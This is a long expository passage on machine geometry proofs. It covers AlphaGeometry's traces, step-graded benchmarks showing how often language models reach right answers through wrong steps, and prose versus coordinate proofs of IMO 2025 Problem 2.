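Step 14 is clear. Step 15 depends on the school theorem that the angle between a tangent and a chord equals the angle the chord subtends on the other side of the circle. The theorem applies because AB is perpendicular to the radius CA, which makes it tangent to the circle at A. A teacher would write "AB is a tangent" and name the theorem. The trace includes neither, although other lines give a reason, such as "Similar Triangles". In step 16 the reader has to spot a pair of alternate angles.

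Anyone who has trained for olympiads can supply these reasons quickly, but doing so over a whole proof is harder. Trinh and Luong report that AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 3 of the 2015 olympiad has 109 steps, and they illustrate it with a condensed version. GCLC needed 591 steps to show that three perpendicular bisectors meet at a point. The programs count steps differently, so the comparison is rough, but AlphaGeometry uses far fewer lines even on much harder problems.

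The most favourable judgement comes from Evan Chen, a mathematics coach and former olympiad gold medallist, who read a selection of the proofs for Google. Chen called them clean and human-readable and praised the use of angles and similar triangles "just as students do". Dai and colleagues called the same system's output non-human-readable, but they were comparing it with prose, while Chen was comparing it with a program that fills pages with coordinate algebra. Both descriptions fit, because an expert can follow the proofs line by line but will find no statement of the overall plan.

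AlphaGeometry2's work was judged more strictly at the 2024 olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes how the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the machine's solutions by the official marking rules. Myers gave the geometry proof the full seven marks. Markers assess whether a proof is complete and correct, so the score is little evidence of how pleasant the proof was to read.

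### How the proofs differ from human ones

That problem concerns an angle at the incentre I of a triangle, the point where its angle bisectors meet, formed by lines to the midpoints of two sides. Incentres and midpoints have little to do with each other, and Chervonyi and colleagues expect a contestant to use trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2 added one point E on the line BI so that angle AEB is a right angle. This gives two pairs of similar triangles that connect the midpoint with the incentre. The system found this within 30 seconds.

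Their other examples follow the same pattern. Most people solve Problem 3 of 2014 by comparing ratios or using inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines. The machine reflected points in four lines and then compared angles. In a shortlisted problem from 2009, the incentre of triangle ABC forms three smaller triangles with its sides. The task is to prove that ABC is equilateral if the incentres of those three triangles form an equilateral triangle. Chervonyi and colleagues knew of only computational solutions or proofs by contradiction. AlphaGeometry2 proved the result by comparing angles and ratios after adding 13 points, most of them centres of circles.

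They describe many of the solutions as showing "superhuman creativity" and say the 13 constructions seem very counter-intuitive at first. The trace lists those 13 points at the start without explaining their purpose. The explanation of what E does in the 2024 proof is good, but people wrote it after studying the output. The program couldn't have printed it, because the language model gives no reason for adding a point and the engine records only the deductions that follow.

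The trace is only partly faithful as an explanation of how the system found the proof. It records deductions that the engine made, but it leaves out the failed suggestions from the search that produced the construction. This gap is easy to see in HAGeo, where a point from a random generator has no geometric reason behind it, yet the printed proof looks the same.

A different search can also find a much simpler proof. Zhu and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry2 used more than ten auxiliary points to solve Problem 6 of 2008, while their own system used two. Duan and colleagues' printed solution also adds two points, both feet of perpendiculars. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) compares its constructions with AlphaGeometry's on problems from the set of 30, including the one from 2004, and reports that they often differ and that it sometimes uses fewer. Trace-back can remove a point that the proof doesn't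 use, but it can't find a different point that would make the proof shorter.

Some newer systems have a language model present the proof. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model proposes individual proof steps as well as points, and an engine accepts or rejects each one. When the goal is proved, the model reviews the proof and writes a short summary of its key steps, but nothing in the procedure checks the summary.

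### A wrong step in a published proof

Trinh and Luong state that a computer checked every AlphaGeometry solution. Duan and colleagues nevertheless found a mistake in one of the 25, the proof for Problem 1 of 2020. Step 9 uses two equalities:

- ∠OPM = ∠ONM
- ∠ODE = ∠ONE

It then concludes that the angles at P and D are equal. This follows only if the angles ONM and ONE are equal, which would be true if M, N and E lay on one line. The proof never shows that they do. Duan and colleagues suspect a programming error and count 24 solved problems instead of 25. They don't say whether the three points are collinear. If the points are, one more step might repair the proof.

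The theorem is true but its proof contains an unjustified step, so this is a false positive from a symbolic engine. Such errors are probably rarer than in a chatbot's prose, and they are easier to locate in a numbered trace, since step 9 lists exactly what it relies on. Still, nobody seems to have reported this one for almost two years. Duan and colleagues had an olympiad gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand, and they recommend this for any such system.

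A second weakness is that the engines establish some facts by checking a numerical drawing, for example that three points do not lie on one line or that two triangles have their corners in the same clockwise order. AlphaGeometry2 prints these checks as part of the proof. A proof that relies on them covers figures arranged like the drawing, so a careful reader has to consider whether the problem allows other arrangements.

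### Wu's method on the same 30 problems

The AlphaGeometry announcement said the previous best system solved 10 of the 30 problems using Wu's method, the algebraic procedure that divides the conclusion by the hypotheses. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, repeated the test with the version of Wu's method in Java Geometry Expert. They translated the problems by hand and found that the program lacked suitable constructions for four of them. It solved 15 of the remaining 26.

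The program ran on an ordinary laptop. Fourteen of the fifteen solutions took less than five seconds each, and the other took three minutes. On the problems it failed to solve, it ran out of memory within five minutes. Two of the problems it solved, Problem 3 from 2021 and half of Problem 1 from 2008, were among the five that AlphaGeometry had missed. The 2021 problem is also the only one of the 30 that GenesisGeo doesn't solve.

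Sinha and colleagues then combined the systems by counting a problem as solved if either one solved it:

| System | Solved, of 30 | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | Traces |
| Wu's method | 15 | Polynomials |
| Engine and Wu's method | 21 | Traces for 14, polynomials for 7 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25, or 24 without the faulty proof | Traces |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 | Traces for 25, polynomials for 2 |
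| HAGeo | 28 | Traces |
| GenesisGeo | 29 | Traces |
| TongGeometry, AlphaGeometry2 | 30 | Traces |

Without a language model, the engine and Wu's method together solve 21 problems, close to the 22.9 that the average silver medallist would have solved, but a third of those 21 solutions contain no geometric steps. Adding Wu's method to the full AlphaGeometry sacrifices much less readability, since only the two extra problems are solved with polynomials alone. Sinha and colleagues argue against dismissing the method merely because people can't read its proofs, and they are right if the reader only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

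The table assumes that the reader gets a trace whenever one exists. But Sinha and colleagues ran Wu's method and the engine side by side and stopped as soon as either succeeded. On the eight of the 21 problems that both can solve, the reader therefore sees only the output of whichever finishes first. That would often be Wu's method, which usually finishes in seconds, while AlphaGeometry's engine averaged 43 seconds per problem in Duan and colleagues' tests on a different machine. Running the engine first, and Wu's method only if the engine fails, would solve the same 21 problems and keep the readable proof for all eight.

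## GeoLaux and other step-graded tests: right answers with wrong steps

Duan and colleagues found one faulty proof among AlphaGeometry's 25. Language models make this kind of mistake far more often, but most tests couldn't measure how often because they checked only the final answer. Since 2025, several groups have also graded the steps. Their figures differ widely, partly because they tested different models and partly because they disagree about what makes a step correct.

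### How GeoLaux scores a solution

*GeoLaux* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,186 plane geometry problems from the Zhongkao, China's entrance exam for senior high school. Of these, 1,418 are calculation problems and 768 are proofs. The official solutions average 6.5 steps, with a maximum of 24, and about 42% of them use auxiliary lines.

The researchers tested 23 models that accept pictures as well as text. Each model had to return a finished solution in numbered steps, one for each "because ... therefore ..." pair, and a short final answer. OpenAI's o4-mini then graded each step 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong), using the problem, the figure, the official solution and the model's solution. Solutions did not lose marks for taking a different route from the official one.

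The marks lead to three scores:

- The answer score is the share of problems with the right final answer.
- The process score is the share with the right final answer and no step marked 0.
- The quality score gives partial credit. Step i of n has the weight e^(−i/n), so an early mistake costs more than a late one. If q is the weighted share of correct steps, the score is 1 + tanh(3.5(q − 1)).

Suppose a solution has the right answer and the marks 1, 0, 1. It gets 1 for its answer and 0 for its process. Its weighted share is 0.68, which the last formula turns into a quality score of about 0.19. (Fu and colleagues' own worked example gives 0.34, but that doesn't follow from their formula.)

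### The gap, model by model

A solution passes on process only if its answer is also correct, so the answer score minus the process score is the rate of false positives, meaning solutions with a right answer but wrong steps. The last column below gives this rate as a share of correct answers.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and every step right | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
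| GPT-4o (2024) | 46.1% | 6.7% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 57.8% | 13.4% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 57.6% | 13.3% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking (2025) | 81.7% | 56.5% | 31% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 92.8% | 72.9% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking (2025) | 90.3% | 75.7% | 16% |
| o3 (2025) | 92.4% | 78.5% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 91.2% | 77.8% | 15% |

The figures for o3 come from a sample of 330 problems, because running it on all of them cost too much.

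The last five rows are thinking models, which draft at length before they answer. Comparing the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much this drafting matters. Every model was told to output only the finished solution, so a thinking model could try things out first, while the others had to get each step right as they wrote it.

Right answers are more likely to contain a wrong step when the problem is longer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10% of right answers contain a wrong step when the official solution has up to four steps, and 30% when it has 13 or more. Some of this increase would occur even if the model were equally accurate at every step. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes four steps without an error in 92% of cases, but 18 steps in only 70%.

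Fu and colleagues also found far more false positives among multiple-choice and proof problems than among problems where the model had to produce its own value. A proof problem states its conclusion, so a model can get the answer right by ending with that statement. Proofs make up 35% of GeoLaux, so the answer scores in the table are easier to earn than they look.

Nearly all models had higher process scores on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, and lower scores on proofs. Fu and colleagues conclude that answer options help a model reason, while a stated conclusion encourages shortcuts. The proof problems may also be harder.

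### A false positive, line by line

Two of the flawed proofs that Fu and colleagues print are by o3. One is for a problem about a triangle ABC with a right angle at B and a point O on AC. A circle with centre O passes through A, is tangent to line BD at D, and crosses OB at M. The task is to prove that BC is also tangent to the circle, given that angles DBO and CBO are equal.

| Step | What o3 wrote, in short | Check |
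|---|---|---|
| 1 | OD is perpendicular to BD, since BD is a tangent. | True |
| 2 | BC is the mirror image of BD in the line OB. | True, because the two angles are equal |
| 3 | The mirror image of D in OB is M, and OM = OD. | The lengths are equal, but M is not the image of D. M lies on the mirror line, so it is its own image. |
| 4 | By symmetry, OM is perpendicular to BC. | False. OM runs along OB, and the perpendicular to BC at B is AB. |
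| 5 | BC meets the circle only at M, so it is a tangent. | The conclusion is true, but M is not on BC. |

If AB = 3 and BC = 4, for instance, M is about 0.41 away from BC.

Renaming one point repairs the proof. Let N be the mirror image of D. Then N lies on BC, ON equals the radius, and ON is perpendicular to BC, so BC touches the circle at N. o3 had the right idea but applied it to a point that was already in the figure. A teacher reading quickly could easily pass this proof, because it has the same structure as the correct one.

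The other proof can't be repaired. Triangle ABC has altitudes AE and BD, and the line through D and E meets the triangle's circumscribed circle at G and H. The task is to prove that CG = CH. o3 first derived that the angles at A and B are both 45°. In such a triangle both altitudes end at C, so D and E coincide and don't determine a line. o3 then wrote "Draw OC ⊥ GH", where O is the centre of the circle. O and C are fixed points, so the line between them can't be drawn at a chosen angle. The step assumes that OC is perpendicular to GH, which the proof needs to establish and from which CG = CH follows at once. ChatGPT's trapezoid proof of 2024 was circular in the same way.

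### Full marks for coordinates

A perfect process score doesn't guarantee that a solution is useful to a pupil. In another GeoLaux problem, D is the midpoint of AC, and the perpendicular to AC at D meets BC at E. It also meets the line through A parallel to BC, at F. The task is to find AB, given that CF = 2, angle FAC = 30° and angle B = 45°.

The official solution shows that AECF is a rhombus, so AF = 2 and AC = 2√3. It then draws the perpendicular from A to BC, which has length √3, and gets AB = √6. o3's solution is correct at every step, but it uses coordinates and never mentions the rhombus. It puts A at (0, 0) and C at (c, 0), finds F from the slope of AF, and obtains CF² = c²/3. This gives c = 2√3, and the law of sines then gives AB = √6.

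The model o3 often solves problems with coordinates. It drew auxiliary lines in only 10% of the sampled problems whose official solution has them, compared with 28.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Fu and colleagues supplied the auxiliary line from the official solution, these rates rose to 41.4% for o3 and 83.6% for Gemini. They note that coordinates make solutions harder for people to interpret, but none of their scores measures this.

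### How reliable is the grader?

The researchers checked the grading by hand on 1,000 solutions by o3, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and GPT-4.1. As the grader, o4-mini judged 99.6% of the answers and 97.2% of the steps correctly. Without the official solution, it judged 94.9% of the steps correctly. The choice of grader makes a big difference, since GPT-4o judged only 82.3% of the steps correctly even with the official solution.

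The grader marks 97.2% of steps correctly, but a single wrong mark can change a solution's process score. If grading errors fell at random, about 17% of solutions of average length would contain at least one, which is roughly the size of the gap for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The errors probably cluster in difficult solutions, though, and many don't change the verdict, for example when the grader misses one of two mistakes. Fu and colleagues report no accuracy for whole solutions, so the 15% is a rough figure. The 85% for GPT-4o is much too large for grading errors to explain.

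o4-mini also graded its own solutions. It had the best process score on the longest problems, which might suggest leniency, but overall it found more false positives in its own work than in that of o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *GeoBench*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can locate a fault. They gave each model a solution that fails to reach its goal and asked it to choose, from four options, where the solution first goes wrong. The best model, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly in 27.9% of cases, compared with 25.7% for random choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.4%, and human experts averaged 52.9%.

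The task differs from marking, so this result is weaker evidence against model graders than it looks. Under GeoBench's definition, a faulty branch seems to consist of valid deductions that lead away from the goal, so it may contain no false statement to find. This would also explain why people with doctorates missed nearly half of the faulty branches.

### Checking values instead of prose

In *Milestones over Outcome*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) check steps numerically, so nobody has to judge prose. They generated problems with formally verified solutions and turned each solution step into a question with a numerical answer. For instance, a step stating that AB and CD are equally long becomes "What is AB/CD?", with the answer 1. The model has to answer all these questions, and the last answer solves the original problem. Their test, GeoGoal, has 256 such problems.

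| Model | Final answer right | Average share of sub-goals right | All sub-goals right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (2025) | 84.0% | 88.3% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 82.8% | 88.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 78.5% | 86.4% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) | 52.3% | 63.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (2025) | 42.6% | 44.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 36.3% | 47.9% | 4.7% |

By this measure, 46% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers come with at least one wrong value, three times the GeoLaux figure, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The sub-goals follow one proof, so a model that solved the problem another way could get a value wrong that its own argument never used. A model may also get a value right by guessing, for example that a ratio is 1 because two segments look equally long.

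The test is more useful for comparing models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B beats Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking by almost ten points on final answers but completes only about an eighth as many full chains. Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings of ten models by final answers and by full chains agree. Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and 0 if there is no relation. They got 0.511, which means that the two scores put 34 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the same order and 11 in opposite orders. (This count treats the printed 8.0% of full chains for Llama 4 Scout as a misprint for 0.8%, which the model's other scores imply.) Someone choosing between two of these models by final answers alone would pick the one with fewer full chains about a quarter of the time.

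### A looser test gives a smaller gap

*DynaSolidGeo* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests models on solid geometry with 503 problem templates whose numbers, labels and viewing angles change at random. Multiple-choice and proof questions are rewritten so that the model has to supply an answer, which removes two of the easiest sources of false positives. A solution counts as "process-qualified" if its answer is right and a judge model scores its reasoning at least 0.75 out of 1. The score depends on whether the steps lead coherently to the result, whether they rely on unsupported facts, and whether they use the problem's key relations.

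Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.0% to 52.6% under this requirement, so 15% of its right answers did not meet it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 32.7% to 28.6%. But Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fell only from 58.2% to 58.1%, and the 30-billion-parameter model in the same family from 65.6% to 65.4%.

It's hard to believe that these two Qwen models almost never reach a right answer by a wrong step, when GeoLaux found wrong steps in 16% of the right answers from a model in the same family. The difference may come from the subject, solid geometry, but the judge is a likelier explanation. The judge was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small text-only model from the same developer as the two models. It gave an overall mark instead of checking each step, and a long chain of thought that corrects itself may well get a high mark that way. GPT-5 had the best answer score, 70.8%, but no process score, because its developer doesn't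 release its reasoning.

In *Beyond Generation and Accuracy*, Dong, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested models that draw auxiliary lines on the figure while they reason. All 600 test problems need such lines. The reasoning had no detected error in 51.8% of MathCanvas-7B's correct answers and 68.5% of CodePlot-CoT-32B's.

The graders found no error in the reasoning behind 15.0% of CodePlot-CoT-32B's wrong answers. Some of these solutions probably start from a misread figure, an error that Dong and colleagues score separately. In others, the graders may have missed a mistake in the reasoning, in which case they would also miss similar mistakes behind right answers.

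### An audit of 390 solutions

The worst rate comes from *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026). Yue and Qu took hard problems from the FormalGeo7k dataset and replaced each figure with a complete list of its given facts in English. They further trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and had it try each problem 16 times. For each of 195 problems with at least one right answer, they selected one solution with the right answer and one convincing solution with a wrong answer, for a total of 390 solutions.

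GPT-5.4 graded every solution in July 2026, one at a time, without access to the reference answer. It had to name the first invalid step, but could also reply that there wasn't enough information to decide. It accepted 12 of the 195 solutions with right answers, rejected 181 and was uncertain about two. It rejected all 195 solutions with wrong answers.

The most frequent first errors were invented relations, such as lines that the solution simply declares parallel, and theorems whose conditions the solution had not established. The others included:

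- similar triangles with the corners matched in the wrong order
- the angle sum applied to three points that the solution had not shown to form a triangle
- an unproved choice between the shorter and longer arc, or between an angle and its supplement
- algebra that doesn't follow from the previous line

Arithmetic slips occurred but were not the main problem.

The 6% acceptance rate is weak evidence about language models in general, because the model was small, the problems were hard, and Yue and Qu picked the solutions for the audit. About 12% of the rejections concern facts, such as the order of points on a circle, that a figure would show but the written list doesn't, so GPT-5.4 may have been too strict there. Even if it was wrong to reject all of those solutions, and all of them had right answers, about 70% of the right-answer solutions would still be faulty.

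The second grader, Claude Fable 5, checked a sample of 34 verdicts and agreed with 33. People checked 20 verdicts and agreed with all of them. This is encouraging, but the human sample included all 12 acceptances and only eight rejections, and the main finding depends on the rejections. Eight agreements out of eight are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 68%. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence, since both may make the same mistakes. The human review also did not confirm that GPT-5.4 had located the first error correctly, which a teacher would need.

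Other results from the same project show that a model's reliability as a grader depends on the task. When GPT-5.4 saw only a problem and a proposed answer, about one in five of the answers it confidently rejected were right. Yue and Qu also trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict which solutions have right answers. When only one of the 16 attempts was right, this grader ranked it first 14.8% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. A strong model that sees the full solution seems good enough to estimate error rates for a large batch, especially if it also has a reference solution. There is much less evidence that it can reliably mark one pupil's proof.

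### Where the wrong steps come from

Fu and colleagues name misread figures and faulty logic as the main weakness of the models they tested. In one problem, a line crosses two parallel lines, and o3 wrongly took two marked angles to lie between the parallels on the same side of the crossing line. It then used the rule that such angles add up to 180°. The misreading would not have affected the answer if both angles had been outside the parallels on the same side, because those also add up to 180°.

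Feng and colleagues tested perception separately by asking which of four statements about relations in a figure was true. People got every question right, while o3 scored 74.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0% and GPT-4o 23.0%, slightly worse than chance. On DynaSolidGeo, misperception was Gemini 2.5 Pro's most common type of error.

On the same test, Wu and colleagues counted 52 more perception errors for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the Qwen model made fewer errors overall. Both are thinking models, so reasoning at length doesn't prevent misreadings. But more accurate perception wouldn't remove all invented relations, because the model in Yue and Qu's audit invented some even though it received the given facts as text.

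**Theorems without their conditions.** In another of Fu and colleagues' examples, AE is the diameter of a circle, and the tangent at B meets the extension of AE at D. C is on the circle, angle BCE is 25°, and the task is to find angle ABD. By the tangent–chord theorem, this angle is half the arc that lies inside it. o3 used the other arc and got 65°. The correct value is 115°, the sum of the 90° between the tangent and the radius at B and the 25° between that radius and AB. If angle ABD had been 90°, the two arcs would have been equal and the mistake would not have changed the answer.

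**Two errors can cancel and give a correct answer.** Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to find angle ADC, where AB is a diameter of a circle, C and D lie on opposite sides of it, and the central angle BOC is 30°. It correctly found that angle ABC is 75°. The angles at B and D are on the same side of the chord AC, so angle ADC is also 75°. Gemini instead treated them as opposite angles of a cyclic quadrilateral, which add up to 180°, and answered 105°. If it had also treated opposite angles as equal, it would have answered 75° despite making two errors.

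A model can reach the right answer by guessing. With four options, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time, and the model can then write a solution that ends at the option it chose. A model can also guess from the figure, because angles that look like right angles usually are. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Geometric Structures?* (2025) introduces GeomRel, a test that addresses this weakness. It describes a configuration and asks how two of its elements are related, for example whether two lines are parallel. Some descriptions don't determine the relation, and a model that assumes the usual picture will get those questions wrong. A model may also recall an answer from its training data.

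Training can reinforce all of these habits. Yue and Qu point out that if a model is rewarded only for its final answer, a lucky guess or a pair of cancelling errors gets the same reward as a valid derivation. They had trained their own model on 4,901 solutions chosen for their right answers, without checking the steps, so it probably learned from many false positives. Chen and colleagues instead rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B for each correct sub-goal, which raised the score a judge model gave its reasoning on GeoGoal from 15.7 to 23.7.

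### Is the gap closing?

On GeoLaux, the share of right answers with a wrong step in the solution fell between 2024 and 2025, from 85% for GPT-4o to about 15% for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that level, the grader's own errors start to make the measurement less reliable.

It is still unclear how often the leading models of 2026 reach right answers through wrong steps. The models that Fu, Chen and Wu and their colleagues graded all date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Dong and colleagues compared the reasoning behind right and wrong answers for MathCanvas-7B and CodePlot-CoT-32B. That comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4, which had an answer score of 71.6% on the same problems when working with an image generator. Human-graded olympiad proofs provide more evidence about stronger models, but cover far fewer problems.

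## IMO 2025 Problem 2: one problem proved in prose and by machine

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had one geometry problem, and at least eight AI systems solved it that year. Some wrote their proofs in prose, and others produced symbolic or formal proofs. Several of the solutions are public. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, credits the problem to Tran Quang Hung of Vietnam.

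Two circles with centres M and N meet at A and B, and the circle centred at M is smaller. The line MN meets the smaller circle at C and the larger one at D, so that C, M, N and D lie on the line in that order. P is the centre of the circle through A, C and D. The line AP meets the smaller circle again at E and the larger one again at F. H is the orthocentre of triangle PMN, the point where its altitudes meet. The task is to prove that the line through H parallel to AP is tangent to the circle through B, E and F.

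An example with numbers makes this easier to follow. Let the radii be 13 and 15, and put the centres at M = (0, 0) and N = (14, 0). Then:

- A = (5, 12) and B = (5, −12)
- C = (−13, 0) and D = (29, 0)
- P = (8, −12) and H = (8, −4)
- E = (7.8, −10.4) and F ≈ (8.23, −13.85)

The circle BEF has its centre at (7, −12.25) and a radius of about 2.02. The line AP has slope −8, and the parallel line through H touches the circle at the point V = (9, −12). V doesn't appear in the problem, and for a reader, the biggest difference between the solutions is whether they mention it.

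### Who solved it, and from what

Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave their models the official problem text. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think wrote its proofs within the competition's 4.5-hour limit. Willison, who blogs about software and AI, quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used three commercially available models. In their pipeline, a model writes a solution, reviews it and then checks it as a marker would, listing critical errors and gaps in the justification. It corrects these and repeats the process. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes five checks.

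The other two teams began with a human-written formal description of the problem. Seed-Geometry, ByteDance's symbolic solver, then solved the problem in two seconds, according to *Seed-Prover* (2025). *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that also has a separate geometry solver.

| System | Input | Output | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think | Official text | About two pages of prose | IMO coordinators |
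| OpenAI's experimental model | Official text | Prose | Three former IMO medallists |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 in the pipeline | Text in ordinary words | Coordinate solutions | The same model, in repeated checks |
| Seed-Geometry | Formal description by people | Symbolic proof | Its own engine, then the IMO |
| Aristotle | Formal description by people | Formal proof | A computer |

The two seconds do not include formalisation, but the speed is still striking. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports that its Lean prover needed three days each for Problems 3 and 4 of the same olympiad and produced proofs of 2,000 and 4,000 lines.

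Seed-Geometry works much like AlphaGeometry, except that ByteDance trained its language model on problems and their constructions without the goal, because this made both training and solving easier. The model therefore can't choose a point based on whether it helps to prove the goal. A reader who wants to know what a point is for has to study the finished proof.

Harmonic's solver is also based on AlphaGeometry. Besides angles and ratios, its engine keeps a table of squared lengths. These can express perpendicularity, because AB is perpendicular to CD exactly when AC² + BD² = AD² + BC². This is the area method's test for perpendicular lines in another form. *Aristotle* discusses the system's solutions to the other four problems it solved, but not its geometry proof.

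### Gemini Deep Think's proof

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) contains the full prose proof. It has five steps, which in short are:

1. PA = PC and MA = MC, so the line PM bisects angle AMC, an exterior angle of triangle AMN. The line PN does the same at N. P is therefore the point where two exterior bisectors of the triangle meet, and AP bisects angle MAN. Call this angle 2φ.
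2. By the tangent–chord theorem in both circles, angle EBF is also 2φ.
3. Let V be the point that makes AMVN a parallelogram. A calculation with vectors shows that VE and VF both equal the difference between the two radii.
4. By the law of cosines, angle EVF is 180° − 2φ. The angles at B and V add up to 180°, so V lies on the circle BEF.
5. Let I be the point where the angle bisectors of triangle AMN meet. A vector formula for the orthocentre shows that VH is parallel to IA and therefore to AP. Since VE = VF, the radius at V is perpendicular to EF, which lies on AP. So it is also perpendicular to VH, and VH is the tangent.

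In the example, the parallelogram gives V = (14 − 5, −12) = (9, −12), as it should.

The proof mixes school theorems with vectors and trigonometry. It uses axes only in step 4, to show that B and V lie on opposite sides of AP. A strong student could draw each step on the figure and would finish knowing where the line touches the circle and why. But the proof gives no reason for choosing V, just as AlphaGeometry's traces list auxiliary points without giving reasons for them.

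Step 2 also has a small gap. The proof compares full angles, which count as equal if they differ by 180°, and then treats the result as an ordinary angle. This is valid only if triangles BEF and BMN have the same orientation, meaning that their vertices, in the order named, both run clockwise or both run counterclockwise. Otherwise angle EBF would be 180° − 2φ, and step 4 would fail. The orientations do match, which can be proved in one line with the axes from step 4, but the proof omits this.

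The gap cost no marks. Google DeepMind reports full marks on all five problems that the model solved.

### The same argument without the point

Grok-4's proof, which Huang and Yang print word for word, looks completely different. It places M at (0, 0), N at (d, 0) and A at (m, h), and writes s for the slope of AP and p for the x-coordinate shared by P and H. It then proves four lemmas, each an identity between polynomials or fractions. Finally, it computes the circle's radius and the distance from its centre to the line, which are equal.

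In these coordinates V would be the point (d − m, −h). It never appears in Grok-4's proof, but three of the four lemmas are facts about it:

| Fact about V | In Deep Think's prose | In Grok-4's algebra |
|---|---|---|
| V is on the circle BEF. | The angles at B and V add up to 180°. | The centre of the circle has x-coordinate d/2. |
| The radius at V is perpendicular to AP. | VE = VF, so V and the centre both lie on the perpendicular bisector of EF. | The centre has y-coordinate (d/2 − m)/s − h. |
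| The line through H parallel to AP passes through V. | VH is parallel to IA, which lies on AP. | s(d − p − m) + y + h = 0, where y is the y-coordinate of H. |

The first row holds because B, at (m, −h), is at the same height as V, and the midpoint between them has x-coordinate d/2. A circle through B therefore also passes through V exactly when its centre has that x-coordinate. The second row gives the direction from V to the centre, which has slope −1/s. The third is the equation of the line with V's coordinates substituted.

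After these lemmas, Grok-4's proof could have ended with one sentence observing that the line passes through a point of the circle and is perpendicular to the radius there. Instead it calculates two more lengths. The proof contains most of the geometric argument, but a reader would have to know the other proof to find it.

Grok-4's proof is hard to read partly because it is poorly written. It uses N and D for two polynomials, although these letters already name points in the figure, and it gives the results of long expansions without the intermediate steps. Adding "let V = (d − m, −h)" before the second lemma would help more than fixing either problem.

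### Why models reach for coordinates

All three models in Huang and Yang's pipeline solved the problem with coordinates. In their first experiments, Huang and Yang told Gemini 2.5 Pro to use coordinates. When they later removed this hint, the model still used them, though finding a proof took more computation. They think the hint only narrows the search. Three proofs of one problem are a small sample, but Fu and colleagues noticed that o3 also tended to use coordinates on school problems. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) contains a similar case, a proof about points inside an angle that puts the vertex at the origin and uses complex numbers.

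The most likely reason is that coordinates require calculation rather than insight. Deep Think's proof depends on finding V, which nothing in the problem suggests. With coordinates, the next step is nearly always clear. The model finds P, then the line AP, then E and F. A model that writes text from left to right, without a figure, is better at calculating these in order than at finding a point like V.

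The pipeline probably strengthens the preference. Its prompts require rigour, and its checker reports every gap in the justification. Proofs built from theorems often have gaps about the order of points, like the one in Deep Think's second step. An algebraic identity holds for every arrangement of the figure, so it leaves fewer such gaps for the checker to report.

Coordinate solutions are also easy to verify by computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof ends by comparing two expressions, T₁ and T₂. T₁ is the distance from the centre to the line multiplied by a factor that depends on the slope, and T₂ is the square of the radius multiplied by the square of that factor. If r and R are the radii of the two given circles and a is half the length of AB, then T₁ = rR/a and T₂ = r²R²/a². Since T₁² = T₂, the line is tangent to the circle. In the example, T₁ is 13 × 15/12 = 16.25. Any computer algebra program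 can confirm each identity in the proof.

But rR/a doesn't explain why the theorem is true. It is part of the formula for a distance, and the proof doesn't connect it with anything in the figure. A pupil could check every step of the proof and know that the theorem is true without being able to say where the line touches the circle.

**Unlike the prose proof, the algebraic proof also works for the other choice of D.** The line MN meets the larger circle twice, and the problem takes D to be the intersection beyond N. Replacing R by −R in Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof moves D to the other intersection. T₁ changes sign, T₁² stays the same, and the theorem still holds. In the example, D moves to (−1, 0), P to (−7, 10.5) and H to (−7, −14), and the new line again touches the new circle at (9, −12). Deep Think's first step fails for this figure because AP no longer bisects angle MAN.

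Kovács and colleagues opened their 2026 talk with this problem, but their version omits D from the ordered list of points, so it allows both positions of D. The sign change shows that this slip is harmless, which would be hard to see from the prose proof.

### The contestant's reply

Human contestants also use coordinates, and a complete coordinate solution receives full marks. It would therefore be unfair to call a model's proof inferior because it uses coordinates.

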